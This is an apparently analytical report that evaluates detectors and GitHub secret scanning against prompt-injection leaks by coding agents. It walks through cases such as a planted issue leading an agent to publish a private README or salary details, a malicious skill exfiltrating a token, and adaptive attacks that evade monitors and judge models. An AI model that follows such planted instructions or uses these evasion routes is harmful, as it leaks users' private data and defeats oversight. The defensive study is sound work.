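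Zavrak does discuss another shortcut, in which a content detector may partly have learned one model's writing style. The harmless sessions come from eight language models, but Fu and colleagues attacked only GLM-4-Flash. Zavrak showed that metadata could not identify the model, but content still might. A test on GLM-4-Flash sessions alone would separate signs of an attack from the model's style, but the dataset contains too few harmless GLM-4-Flash sessions. The content scores may therefore be too high, and the gap between metadata and content may be smaller than it appears.

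### When only a call's input changes

Content was least useful when the attack changed only a call's arguments, for example by substituting another file path. In one test run, GraphSAGE caught 21 of 57 such sessions, a recall of 0.368. Its recall was 0.818 when only the response had changed and 0.869 when both had. According to Zavrak, replacing a single value may change the embedding of the arguments too little to stand out from normal variation. Zavrak does not break down XGBoost's recall by which part of the call changed.

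Reading a private repository instead of a public one is a similar change. In GitLost, the agent requested the README of `poc` and then the README of `testlocal`, and the two requests would look almost identical apart from the repository's name. The name `testlocal` doesn't indicate that the repository is private, so its embedding can't either. The responses contain different text, but a private README often reads much like a public one.

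The similarity is limited to that one call. An injected agent's session also contains the planted issue in the response to an earlier call and private text in the arguments of the public write. A content detector would therefore have more evidence than in Zavrak's weakest case. It might still miss the attack, because the planted issue in the Pacman session looked like a clumsy feature request and the leaked text was ordinary prose.

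A simple lookup detects the private read itself better than an embedding does. Invariant's one-repository rule compares the `repo` values of two calls, so it detects a change of repository that barely alters the embedding. A monitor with a list of the organisation's private repositories can also check whether the new repository is on it.

### Alarms in 10,000 sessions

AUROC does not show how many alarms somebody would have to check. At Zavrak's threshold, XGBoost had a recall of 0.927 and a false positive rate of 0.071 on RAS-Eval. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions, of which 10 are attacked:

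- attacks caught: 10 × 0.927 ≈ 9
- false alarms: 9,990 × 0.071 ≈ 709

Only about 1.3% of the alarms would be real. At five minutes each, the false ones would take a reviewer about 59 hours. In Zavrak's RAS-Eval data, where 86% of the sessions are attacked, about 99% of the alarms would be real at the same two rates. The assumed rate of one attack per 1,000 sessions is high, because the Radware census found an attack in only about one in 1,800 items even on Gemini CLI.

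The other detectors would do worse:

| Detector and dataset | Attacks caught out of 10 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, RAS-Eval | 9.3 | 709 | 1.3% |
| GraphSAGE with content, RAS-Eval | 7.7 | 1,069 | 0.7% |
| Random forest, RAS-Eval | 9.7 | 1,908 | 0.5% |
| Random forest, ATBench | 6.1 | 2,108 | 0.3% |
| XGBoost, ATBench | 6.4 | 2,737 | 0.2% |

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but also lower recall somewhat, and this dataset is too small to show whether false alarms would fall enough. For half of XGBoost's alarms to be real at the same recall, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Each test run has only about 120 harmless sessions, a fifth of the 605, so a single false alarm in a run gives a rate of about 0.8%.

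A more promising approach is to run the detector only on sessions that contain a read-then-publish sequence. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 sessions contain one, including all 10 attacked sessions. XGBoost would still catch about 9 attacks but raise only about 13 false alarms, a precision of about 41%. This assumes its false positive rate stays the same, which is optimistic because harmless sessions with this sequence look more like attacks than the average session does.

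The company would also need labelled attacks to train the detector. Zavrak considers this manageable because one of the networks reached an AUROC of 0.800 with a tenth of the RAS-Eval labels, but that tenth includes about 300 attacked sessions. If one session in 1,000 were attacked, the company would have to examine about 300,000 of its own sessions to find that many, so in practice it would have to stage attacks itself. Zavrak also tried training a network on harmless sessions first, which might have reduced the number of labels needed, but this gave no reliable advantage.

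### Why enumeration remains untested

Neither the attacks nor the features in the experiment allowed enumeration to affect the metadata score, so the weak score doesn't show that the pattern of an agent's calls is useless for detection.

None of the RAS-Eval tasks is described as working with GitHub repositories. In its attacks, the test software altered calls that the agent was already expected to make. Fu and colleagues found unnecessary tool calls in 10.13% of attacked runs and 13.75% of runs without an attack, so there was no increase in extra calls to detect. An issue that asks for information about all of an author's repositories, as in the Pacman session, sends the agent searching through them, which the RAS-Eval attacks did not do.

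Zavrak's metadata also leaves out most of what a monitor would use to recognise enumeration:

- **Time.** The features contain no timestamps, so fifty reads in a minute look the same as fifty reads in a day.
- **Breadth.** Taking the average and maximum discards the number of calls. A session that reads files from twelve repositories looks much like one that reads from four, if the tools and the lengths of the responses are similar.
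- **Novelty.** The hash of the arguments doesn't show whether the agent has used a repository before.
- **Visibility.** No feature records whether a repository is private or public.
- **Order.** Edges run in both directions, so a private read before a public write produces the same connection as a private read after it.

Other researchers have built metadata detectors that keep some of this information. For example, Abbasi and colleagues tested one that reads tool names in order, without giving it access to content.

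Zavrak's experiment also defines "metadata" more narrowly than security teams usually do. A security team would count a repository's name as metadata, and GitHub's audit log often includes the name along with the repository's visibility. In the experiment, the name is part of the tool call's arguments, so only the content detectors could read it. A GitHub monitor that uses repository names and visibility, but not file text, falls between the two options that Zavrak compared.

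Zavrak's detectors also judge a session only after its last call, and Zavrak recommends them for audits and investigations rather than blocking. Detection at that point is too late to stop most leaks, but it can be in time in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which holds the output until the agent has finished.

### A detector that flagged routine work

*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026) describes a language model trained to recognise attacks spread over several steps. The model read traces in the style of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Each trace recorded the time of every step, the agent, the tool call with its parameters, and whether it succeeded, so the model had the timing and order that Zavrak's features left out.

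Del Rosario started from a security model with eight billion parameters and trained it on 80,851 examples. In a test on 30 hand-labelled traces, it identified 9 of the 15 malicious ones, a recall of 60%. It also called 10 of the 15 harmless traces malicious, a false positive rate of 66.7%. At these rates, it would catch 6 attacks and raise 6,660 false alarms in the example of 10,000 sessions.

The model labelled the remaining 11 traces "suspicious" and none harmless, so it would have flagged all 30 if a "suspicious" label also raised an alarm.

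In one false alarm, an agent queried a database, turned the result into a PDF and emailed the report, and the model classified this as data exfiltration. It also misclassified a routine job that tested, built and deployed code as an attempt to gain extra permissions. Del Rosario attributes these errors to the training data, an estimated 90% of which dealt with attacks, which led the model to classify any job with several steps as a threat. Telling the model in a new prompt that most business workflows are harmless, and including an example of each kind, did not change the results.

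Because the test included only fifteen harmless traces, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 85%. Even 42% would be too high for automatic blocking, and Del Rosario recommends the model only for monitoring with human review. Although the same model answered 74% of multiple-choice security questions correctly, it evidently could not judge real sequences of calls reliably.

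Zavrak cites the 66.7% figure as a weakness of earlier work, although the paper's comparison table wrongly lists the detector as XGBoost or a random forest. A detector has to learn from many harmless sessions before it can tell an unusual sequence from a routine one. Del Rosario's model was trained on too few, so its failure doesn't show that timing and order are useless.

### What Datadog's own logs lacked

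A detector can use content and order only if the log records them. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney describe this problem at Datadog, which monitors its internal agents with its own product, AI Guard. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* reports that application logs may record an agent's final API call without the prompt, retrieved content or tool result that led to it. On GitHub, such a log might show that an agent posted a comment but omit the instruction in a stranger's issue that led the agent to post it.

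Datadog therefore began to collect data on the whole session, and it records the identities of people and agents separately. Levine and colleagues recommend recording three identities for each action: whoever started the work, the agent that requested the action, and the account the receiving service recognised.

Even a complete record of the model's inputs and outputs can miss an attack. Datadog's researchers reproduced one in which commands in a malicious Claude Code skill sent the user's GitHub token to the attacker before the model received any of the skill's text. The model then refused to run the skill, so a monitor that judged the session by the model's response would have recorded a successful refusal even though the attacker already had the token.

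One of Datadog's own detections flags sessions that contain both a prompt that looks like an attempt to extract data and a tool response with sensitive data. The team limited it to credentials and certain kinds of personal information, because agents routinely handle items such as email addresses. The private README in GitLost contained neither, so this detection would not have flagged it. After an alert, the reviewer still has to find another event that shows the data leaving, which on GitHub could be the public write.

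Levine and colleagues give no recall or false positive rate for their detections. They describe one source of false alarms, agents that grade stored conversations, which can contain text that resembles prompt injection. Datadog evaluates these agents separately because they cannot call tools or act for a user.

Datadog also suggests comparing an agent's prompts and tool calls with its normal behaviour. TraceAegis takes a related approach and checks new sessions against learned templates. Levine and colleagues treat a deviation as a reason to investigate, since an agent can act unusually without crossing any security boundary.

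## Checking each call against legitimate runs and the user's request

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a broken installation link in the public repository `widget`. The agent reads the issue that reports the broken link, reads the README of the private repository `widget-internal`, and then opens a pull request on `widget` that includes passages from the private README. The user's token and the list of permitted tools allow all three calls. The pull request is a leak if a stranger's text in the issue led the agent to the private README, but the same calls would be legitimate if the user had asked the agent to copy the private installation steps into the public guide.

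Three research systems look for the difference in separate ways. TraceAegis compares a session with earlier ones, Agent-Sentry traces where a call's arguments came from, and AttriGuard tests whether the agent would still make the call if the text it has read were phrased less like commands. Their developers did not test this case, but the published designs show what evidence each system would need to flag the call.

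### TraceAegis: the usual order and meaning of calls

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, describe a detector that learns from harmless sessions. It uses a gateway's record of each tool call, including the arguments, the response and the order. It doesn't need the agent's instructions or reasoning, which a monitor often can't obtain. One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments, and the method works on it as follows:

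1. A program assigns each tool a level according to how early the agent uses it. Tools that appear in either order, such as those for orthopaedics and psychiatry, share a level.
2. The program splits each session into short chains with one tool from each level. A session that ends with visits to two departments becomes two chains.
3. A language model writes a rule for each chain, for example that knee pain leads to orthopaedics. It then merges the rules for identical chains, so that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
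4. In a new session, TraceAegis flags any chain of tools it has not seen before. If every chain is familiar, a language model checks the session against the learned rules. A patient with foot pain whom the agent sends to the ear, nose and throat department would fail this check.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on this agent and on one that handles a company's purchase requests. For each agent, they recorded 1,300 harmless sessions and 300 abnormal ones. In half of the abnormal sessions, an improper request or text planted in a tool's response caused the agent to make a malicious sequence of calls that it had not made before. The other half had a familiar sequence of calls but the wrong content, such as a psychiatric referral for back pain.

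With the two best language models, TraceAegis caught 93% to 97% of the abnormal sessions. The published precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 3% to 8% of the harmless sessions. With Gemma 3, a smaller model, it flagged 36% of the harmless hospital sessions. Liu and colleagues do not report how long a check takes or how much it costs.

They also tried TraceAegis on an agent that searches for vulnerabilities in a technology company's code. In one attack, hidden text in a public repository's configuration file made the agent write its report before it had finished its checks. TraceAegis flagged 132 of the 140 sessions in which the company's testers had altered the sequence of calls, a recall of 94%. This result doesn't measure false alarms.

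The order of the calls in the `widget` session would probably look normal, because an agent reads private and public files with the same tool, and many ordinary fixes consist of reading an issue, reading a file and opening a pull request. TraceAegis could flag the session only if it had learned a rule that the file must come from the same repository as the pull request, or that the file must be public.

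Even then, the comparison might be too lenient. The language model is instructed to accept a match if one item in each set of conditions is similar, and to tolerate extra or missing items. A private README about installation could therefore match a rule learned from public installation guides. TraceAegis also doesn't receive the user's request, so it couldn't determine whether the user had asked for the private text. And because it checks recorded sessions, the pull request would already be public by the time it raised an alarm.

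### Agent-Sentry: where each argument came from

Agent-Sentry, a different system from AgentSentry, does use the user's request. Its developers built on AgentDojo, a widely used test environment for prompt injection. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, and later versions have more than 900. An agent works with simulated email and files, bank accounts, travel bookings or Slack messages, and some of the text it reads contains an attacker's instructions.

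*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo places these instructions where untrusted text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. After the agent has finished, a fixed program, rather than a language model, checks whether the attack succeeded, for instance by checking whether money has left the account. AgentDojo has no code-hosting tasks, but a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, includes a GitHub agent.

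Sequeira and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, added a field to each tool in which the agent must state the source of every argument. The source can be the user's request or an earlier call, and the agent also states whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Agent-Sentry removes these fields before the tool runs. It divides reading tools into trusted and untrusted ones, depending on whether outsiders can influence what they return. It checks only calls that have an effect, such as sending or deleting something, in up to three steps:

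1. **Classifier.** An XGBoost model estimates the probability that the call is malicious. Its 17 features include the number of earlier calls, the share of arguments from untrusted sources and the number of values that appear word for word in untrusted text. It allows the call below 0.33 and blocks it from 0.66 upwards.
2. **Allowlist.** If the probability lies between these limits, a program checks values such as recipients and account numbers. It allows the call if they are known from legitimate runs and come from trusted sources.
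3. **Judge.** A language model decides the remaining cases. It compares the call with the user's request and reads short excerpts of any untrusted text that supplied an argument. It should accept a value from an ordinary description but reject one from a passage that gives orders.

To get enough training data, Sequeira and colleagues had a language model write 757 new tasks for the agents in AgentDojo and AgentDyn. They recorded 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 runs in which an attack succeeded, then replayed them through Agent-Sentry. It allowed 96.4% of the harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of the attacks.

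The GitHub agent did worse on both counts, with 91.8% of harmless runs allowed and 95.8% of attacks blocked. The developers explain that this agent often has a good reason to use values from an issue. In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions with 10 attacks, a check with these rates would stop nine or ten attacks and interrupt about 819 harmless sessions.

The judge takes 1.2 seconds, but only 3.1% of decisions reach it, so the average delay is small, at about 0.04 seconds per checked call.

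In the `widget` session, Agent-Sentry would allow the private read without checking it, because reading changes nothing. It would check the pull request, but its features describe whether a source is trustworthy, not whether it is confidential. Outsiders can't edit a company's private README. If the tool that reads it counts as trusted, the leak looks like a legitimate use of company material. If the tool counts as untrusted because it also reads strangers' files, many harmless documentation changes look suspicious too.

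The allowlist would not decide this case, since it omits free text and has no entry for a repository's name. The judge could flag the call if it detected that the user had asked only for a working link. Its instructions about orders might not help, because the published text comes from an ordinary README. The order to use that README is in the issue, which the judge may not see because it receives excerpts only from text that supplied an argument.

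### AttriGuard: whether the agent would still make the call

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, look for the cause of a call by running part of the session again. They reason that a user's request is normally enough to explain why an agent uses a tool, while the text it reads supplies details. In an attack, the text itself has to push the agent towards the tool. AttriGuard weakens that push and checks whether the agent still makes the same call:

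1. The agent proposes a call, and AttriGuard holds it.
2. A language model rewrites the text the agent has read. It turns structured data into sentences and commands into reports, so that "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
3. The agent's model chooses its next call again, with the same history of actions but the rewritten text.
4. If the second run produces the same call, AttriGuard lets the original go ahead. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the call still fits the user's request. If the second run doesn't use that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

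The original run keeps the unmodified text because rewriting can lose details. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, an agent that worked only from rewritten text completed 62% of harmless tasks, compared with 71% under AttriGuard.

He and colleagues ran 882 AgentDojo attack cases with each of four standard attack templates. None succeeded against defended agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded an average of 17% and 15% of the time, respectively, so both models already resisted most of them.

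The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 60% to 54% with Llama but rose from 58% to 67% with Gemini. The usual loss, according to He and colleagues, is about 3%. The average time per task, measured under attack, rose from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds with Llama. The paper gives no time per call, but every step in which the agent calls a tool needs a second run of the model.

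AttriGuard is the only one of the three that could stop the `widget` leak at the private read, because it also checks read-only calls. When the planted instruction is reworded as a description of the issue's contents, an agent asked to fix a link would probably not read the private README, so AttriGuard would block the original read. If the user had asked for the private installation steps, both runs would read the README and the work could continue. AttriGuard can distinguish these cases without past sessions or a list of private repositories.

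It does need a user request that limits the task. He and colleagues exclude cases in which the user lets an outsider's text decide what to do, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file". The user in the Pacman session came close to this by telling the agent to address the open issues. The planted request for information about the author's other repositories is still an open issue after the rewriting, so the second run might follow it too. A workflow that answers whatever the public asks, as in GitLost, has the same weakness.

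### New tasks can look like attacks

A defence that learns from legitimate runs may block a legitimate task just because it is new. Sequeira and colleagues measured this by training Agent-Sentry on tasks they had generated and testing it on the original tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The share of harmless runs it allowed fell from 96.4% to 64.4%. The table gives the results for the GitHub agent, including those for a version that replaces the classifier with rules built from eleven hand-written tests.

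| Tasks in the test | First step | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tasks | Classifier | 91.8% | 95.8% |
| Generated tasks | Rules | 85.0% | 84.5% |
| Original tasks, not used in training | Classifier | **53.9%** | 84.1% |
| Original tasks, not used in training | Rules | 61.5% | 95.2% |

The original tasks provided only 126 harmless runs across seven agents, so the GitHub percentages are imprecise. They are still a better guide to new work than the figures in the paper's abstract (95.1% of harmless runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked), because those come from rules that the developers fitted and tested on the same runs.

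Sequeira and colleagues reply that the original tasks are unrealistic. The users in these tasks leave every important detail to a file, for example by asking the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient or the amount. Sequeira and colleagues argue that real users would usually state at least one of these. They also expect that companies will have far more runs to learn from and will update the system as new kinds of work appear.

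More data should help an agent whose job stays the same, but the point about unrealistic requests is weaker on GitHub. Developers do tell agents to fix an issue without repeating its contents, so the details come from text that a stranger may have written.

TraceAegis would work less well on a general coding assistant than on the hospital agent, which follows a fixed workflow. It treats every unfamiliar chain of tools as an anomaly, and a developer's requests can produce new chains every day. TraceAegis is better suited to an agent that only sorts bug reports.

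AttriGuard doesn't learn from past runs, but long tasks give it more chances to block a harmless call by mistake. If each harmless call had a 1% chance of failing the test, about 17% of sessions with 18 calls would contain at least one failure. AgentDojo's travel tasks take up to 18 calls, and the share that Llama completed fell by about 20% under AttriGuard. He et al. suggest asking the user to confirm a doubtful call instead of blocking it. That would let some harmless calls through, but users may approve harmful ones too, since few developers in Anthropic's test refused even a clearly dangerous command.

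### Attackers can mislead the judge

All three systems use a language model for some decisions, and an attacker may be able to influence that model too. Agent-Sentry's judge reads excerpts that can contain the attacker's text. When Sequeira and colleagues used the judge alone, its performance depended heavily on its instructions. It blocked 95.4% of attacks and allowed 98.0% of harmless runs with carefully tuned instructions, compared with 75.5% and 82.0% with basic instructions.

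Sequeira and colleagues respond by using the judge as little as possible. When the classifier is the first step, only 4.2% of the GitHub agent's decisions reach the judge, compared with 53.2% when the rules come first. Limiting the judge's use protects against attacks that the earlier steps can recognise, but it offers less protection against a leak like the one in the `widget` session, where the judge may be the only step that could flag the problem. They acknowledge that the judge cannot reliably catch an attack that resembles ordinary content.

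The agent is another weak point, because it reports the sources of its own arguments and may already be under the attacker's influence. Agent-Sentry checks these reports against the text of earlier responses. For example, if the agent reports that it copied a value from a trusted source, a program checks that the value appears there. The developers say such checks reduce the problem but don't remove it.

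In AttriGuard, the model that rewrites text is directly exposed to the attacker, while the judge sees only the user's request and the competing calls. He et al. found that some attacks in their tests targeted these two models, but none succeeded. They credit the models' narrow instructions and the small amount of text each one receives.

### Whether the benchmarks are hard enough

AttriGuard's attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo is impressive only if the attacks are difficult to stop, and a much simpler defence also reached zero. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) had a language model remove suspected instructions from each tool response before the agent read it. The filter didn't use past runs, check where a call's arguments came from or run the agent a second time. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, it cut the attack success rate from 57.7% to 0%,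 but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks (74%, down from 83%). AttriGuard's result therefore doesn't show that its more elaborate method is better.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found errors in how AgentDojo measures useful work. Some attacks overwrite information the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so even an agent that ignores the attack can't complete the task. In another task, the program that checks the result requires exactly one new message in a user's inbox, so an agent that sends the correct message and one other fails. After the researchers corrected such errors, the share of tasks that an undefended agent completed under attack rose from 61% to 72%.

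They found a larger error in Agent Security Bench, which He and colleagues used as a second test of AttriGuard. The benchmark's software adds the attacker's tools to those the agent has selected and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its tools freely, the success rate fell from 74% to 9%, so most of the apparent successes were due to the test's design.

Weak attacks can also hide differences between defences. *AgentDojo* describes its own attacks as relatively simple. On its standard attacks, the filter failed in 0% of cases and PromptArmor, another defence that removes planted instructions, failed in 0.5%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues then used more deceptive attacks on the Slack tasks and had a language model revise each failed attack for up to ten rounds. The filter failed in 30% of these cases and PromptArmor in 75.5%.

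He and colleagues tested AttriGuard against an attacker who knew how the defence worked and had 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo cases. The attacker succeeded in four cases with Gemini and six with Llama. MELON, a rival defence, had stopped every standard attack on the same cases with Gemini, but it failed in 82% of them against this kind of attacker. Raising the limit to 500 attempts gave the attacker no further success against AttriGuard with Gemini.

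All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a website, which can look like a reasonable part of many tasks. These results are stronger evidence than the zero on standard attacks, although AttriGuard's developers ran the attacks themselves. The results can't be compared directly with the 30% for the filter, because the attackers, cases and models were different.

There is less evidence for the other two systems. Agent-Sentry blocked 91% to 92% of attacks worded in three different ways, but its developers did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence. Liu and colleagues report no such test for TraceAegis.

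A better benchmark for leaks through GitHub would include both versions of the `widget` session. In one, a stranger's issue leads the agent to the private README, and in the other, the user asks for it. Both versions make the same calls, so a defence that blocks every such sequence would fail on the harmless version, and one that allows every permitted tool would fail on the attack.

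## GitHub's scan of writes to public repositories for credentials

In the `widget` example, a monitor could judge the pull request only if it had access to the user's instructions. A write that contains a working password or access key is easier to judge, because hardly any task gives an agent a good reason to publish one. GitHub can therefore block such a write based on its text alone. It calls the search for credentials "secret scanning", and it calls the version that blocks a write before it goes through "push protection".

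### How a scanner recognises a credential

Many companies give the credentials they issue a recognisable form, and GitHub (2021) redesigned its own tokens to have one. The old tokens were 40 hexadecimal characters long, the same format as Git commit identifiers. The new ones began with a prefix for the type of token, such as `ghp_` for a personal access token, and ended with a six-character checksum, which a program can recalculate to test whether the token is well formed. GitHub expected the prefix alone to reduce the false positive rate to 0.5%.

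The made-up token `ghx_1234567893jZRME` follows the same plan, but it has a prefix that GitHub doesn't use and only nine characters where a GitHub token has 30 random ones. A scanner would check it as follows:

1. It finds the prefix `ghx_`.
2. It confirms that exactly 15 letters and digits follow.
3. It separates the first nine characters, `123456789`, from the checksum, `3jZRME`.
4. It applies CRC32, a standard formula that turns any text into a number, to the nine characters. The result is 3,421,780,262.
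5. It writes that number in Base62, which uses the digits 0–9 and the letters A–Z and a–z as its 62 symbols. The result is `3jZRME`, so the token passes.

If someone changes the 9 to an 8 to make a harmless example for a manual, the checksum no longer matches and the scanner can ignore the string. A random ending would match about once in 57 billion tries. However, a revoked token still passes, because the checksum depends only on the token's characters.

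Token formats also change. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) announced longer tokens for GitHub Apps and for jobs in GitHub Actions, where workflow agents run. These tokens keep the prefix `ghs_` but grow from 40 characters to about 520, and their length varies. GitHub warned that a pattern such as `ghs_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}` (the prefix followed by 36 letters or digits) may no longer match. The new format has an underscore soon after the prefix, which interrupts the run of letters and digits. A company whose gateway uses this pattern could therefore miss the token that an attacker would want from a workflow agent.

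Some scanners look for strings that seem random. They often use Shannon entropy, which measures how varied the characters in a string are:

*H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the string made up of character *i*. The word `password` scores 2.75 bits per character and `123456789` scores 3.17, although both are weak passwords. Commit identifiers also score highly but are harmless. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that older detection techniques often have high false positive rates.

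Context can help identify credentials that have no fixed format. Help Net Security's *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code* (2026) describes a classifier that GitHub trained for this purpose. Regular expressions, which describe text patterns, first pick out candidates. The classifier then scores each one using the file path, the variable names and the surrounding text. The same string is more likely to be a credential in a line that opens a database connection than in a list of file checksums. A comment written by an agent gives the classifier less context, since it has no file path and often no variable names.

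The most direct way to test whether a credential still works is to check with its issuer, as GitHub did when it cleaned up its own repositories. A program can test a GitHub token by using it to request the owner's profile. Status code 200 means the token is active, 401 means it is invalid or revoked, and 403 or 429 is inconclusive. GitHub avoided further requests with these tokens, and it involved its privacy and legal teams because even a harmless request uses a credential that may belong to somebody else.

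The cleanup began with more than 20,000 alerts. About 18,000 of them came from five repositories. The credentials in those 18,000 alerts were all inactive, and many were realistic fakes for testing the scanner.

### From code pushes to an agent's tool calls

In August 2025, GitHub extended the scan to the remote MCP server it hosts. The server now checks the inputs of every tool call that involves a public repository. That includes issues and comments, which don't pass through a code push, and read-only calls, since an agent could put a key into a search query. If the server finds a credential, it blocks the call by default and returns an explanation that the agent can use. The user also gets a link to bypass the block, unless they have opted out of push protection for their account. The scan is free for public repositories.

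GitHub has since added to its scanning in several ways:

| Date | Change | What starts the scan |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Preview of MCP tools that scan code changes on request | The agent, when someone asks it to |
| May 2026 | General release of these tools | The agent, when someone asks it to |
| By July 2026 | Automatic MCP protection for private repositories with GitHub Advanced Security | Any tool call |
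| October 2026 | Private preview of the context classifier in push protection | Any push |
| By November 2026 | Secret scanning in Copilot's security review | The review |

In March, GitHub (2026) previewed tools that send an agent's code changes to the scanning engine before a commit or pull request and return the location of any credential found. The tools work only for repositories with GitHub Secret Protection, a paid product. Since their general release in May, they have followed the organisation's or repository's existing push protection settings (GitHub, 2026).

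These tools help a developer who wants to avoid a mistake. They are little use against an injection, because the agent has to start the scan, and planted instructions to publish a key won't include a request to check for keys first. The automatic scan is the one that matters for this kind of attack because it runs without the agent's cooperation.

GitHub's documentation is less clear about private repositories. In May 2026, *What is push protection?* still described the protection of MCP calls as limited to public repositories. By July, GitHub described it as on by default for private repositories with Advanced Security too, even if push protection is off in the repository's settings. This makes little difference to public leaks, but it can keep an agent from copying a key into a private repository that hundreds of employees can read.

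Help Net Security's *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (2026) reports that GitHub planned to open the classifier to paying organisations on its Team and Enterprise Cloud plans later in October. The classifier extends password detection to code pushes. GitHub's *Copilot secret scanning for generic passwords is generally available* (2024) says that, at general release, password detection was not part of push protection and did not search issues or pull requests. The 2026 announcement concerns code pushes, so the classifier may not check the comments that a team's agents post. The team can test this by having an agent post a dummy password in a comment in a test repository.

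The newest addition is in Copilot's security review, which can find credentials in code changes before anyone merges the changes, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning on demand for developers and agents*. In a public repository, this check comes late because the pull request is already visible.

### What the scan would have made of the salary

When GitHub announced the feature in August 2025, it acknowledged that the feature "won't stop non-secret data leaks". GitHub also said that the feature doesn't cover anything a model does outside tool calls or any channel that GitHub doesn't scan, such as a direct connection to an outside server.

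The leak in the Pacman session three months earlier was of this kind. The salary, the relocation plan and the project's name have no provider's prefix or checksum and no issuer that could confirm they are still active, and a sentence about moving abroad doesn't resemble a password in its context. The scan would not have blocked the pull request even if it had been in place and worked perfectly.

### Custom patterns for names and numbers

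An organisation can narrow this gap with custom patterns, which are regular expressions describing the text it wants to protect. GitHub searches for matching text as it would for a credential. Since December 2022, Advanced Security customers have been able to make a custom pattern block a push as well as raise an alert (GitHub, 2022).

The table applies the idea to the Pacman leak and to two invented formats for customer numbers.

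| Private text | Possible pattern | Harmless text that also matches |
|---|---|---|
| The project name Jupiter Star | The exact name | An announcement of the project after its launch |
| A salary | A currency sign and five or six digits | Prices, budgets and test data |
| A plan to move to South America | None that would be useful | |
| Customer number `KD-482913` | `KD-` and six digits | Invented numbers in documentation |
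| Customer number `482913` | Any six digits | Dates, colour codes and error numbers |

A pattern for Jupiter Star would have matched the pull request, and blocking it would also have kept the salary private because both were in the same text. But the pattern would not have matched a pull request that mentioned only the salary. The owner would also have needed to think to add the name in advance, and a company that starts new projects every month has to keep its list current.

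A scan can find customer numbers with a distinctive prefix nearly as easily as GitHub tokens. It can't reliably pick out plain six-digit customer numbers, because public code is full of other six-digit numbers. A company that can choose a new format could add a prefix just to make its customer numbers easier to find. Vercel's *Introducing new token formats and secret scanning* explains that the web hosting company added prefixes to its access tokens for this purpose.

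GitHub's *Configuring which secret scanning patterns are included in push protection* (2025) introduced settings for whole organisations and enterprises, which administrators could not at the time limit to particular repositories. If a company used such a setting to block the name Jupiter Star, the people working on Jupiter Star could no longer commit a file containing the name to their own private repository. This is no problem for a credential, since a key shouldn't be in a private repository either. But a project name belongs in the project's private repository and not in a public one, so the pattern needs to treat the two differently.

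An organisation's settings cover its own repositories, so they presumably have no effect when an agent posts the name on someone else's open-source project. A gateway could apply the same regular expression to every public write, whoever owns the destination.

False alarms are easier to estimate here than for most detectors, because GitHub's dry run, which InfoQ (2023) recommends, shows what a new pattern would match before anyone switches it on. If a dry run on a company's public repositories returns 300 matches and a reviewer finds them all harmless, the pattern isn't fit to block anything, though it may still be good enough for alerts. Somebody has to maintain those alerts by hand, since GitHub's automated checks can't determine whether a customer number is "active". GitHub's *Secret scanning pattern updates and product improvements* (2026) added a way for teams to record that judgment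 themselves.

### How many credentials get through

Credentials leak on a large scale even without an attack. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has an interest in high counts, but GitHub's own estimate of roughly one new secret in public code every two seconds, or about 16 million a year, is of the same order.

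The number of credentials found seems to have grown mostly because there is more code. GitGuardian found that public commits rose by 43% in 2025, faster than the number of secrets in them. According to Help Net Security, GitHub screened 2.84 times as many public pushes in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and 2.59 times as many contained credentials. GitHub found no statistically detectable trend in the share of pushes containing credentials.

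GitGuardian found that commits written with AI assistance leaked secrets at twice the usual rate. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* adds that leaked secrets for AI services rose by 81%. This doesn't prove that the assistants caused the leaks, because people may use them more for new projects or for projects that need many keys.

Of the new secrets GitHub detects, push protection blocks about 30% before they enter a repository's history, and GitHub finds the other 70% after exposure. Push protection's recall must be below 30%, because the total excludes secrets that GitHub never detects. GitHub says the classifier could more than double the number of secrets that push protection can block.

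The low share is partly deliberate. Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Push Protection* explains that push protection blocks only patterns GitHub considers highly reliable, because a mistaken block interrupts someone's work. GitHub has been widening the selection, and in April 2026 it added credentials for Figma, Google Cloud and several other services to its default blocks.

In a test on public traffic, the classifier's precision was 13% higher than that of the large language model it replaced, and its recall was 19% higher. These are relative gains, so the new precision would be 56.5% if the old one was 50%, or about 90% if it was 80%. Nobody outside GitHub can tell which is closer.

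GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes an earlier improvement, a language model that checks how a program uses a suspected secret, for example whether it passes the value to a database. The model removed 75.76% of a set of alerts that customers had already confirmed as false. Because the set contained no real secrets, this result also doesn't show how many of them the model would wrongly remove, and GitHub doesn't report that number.

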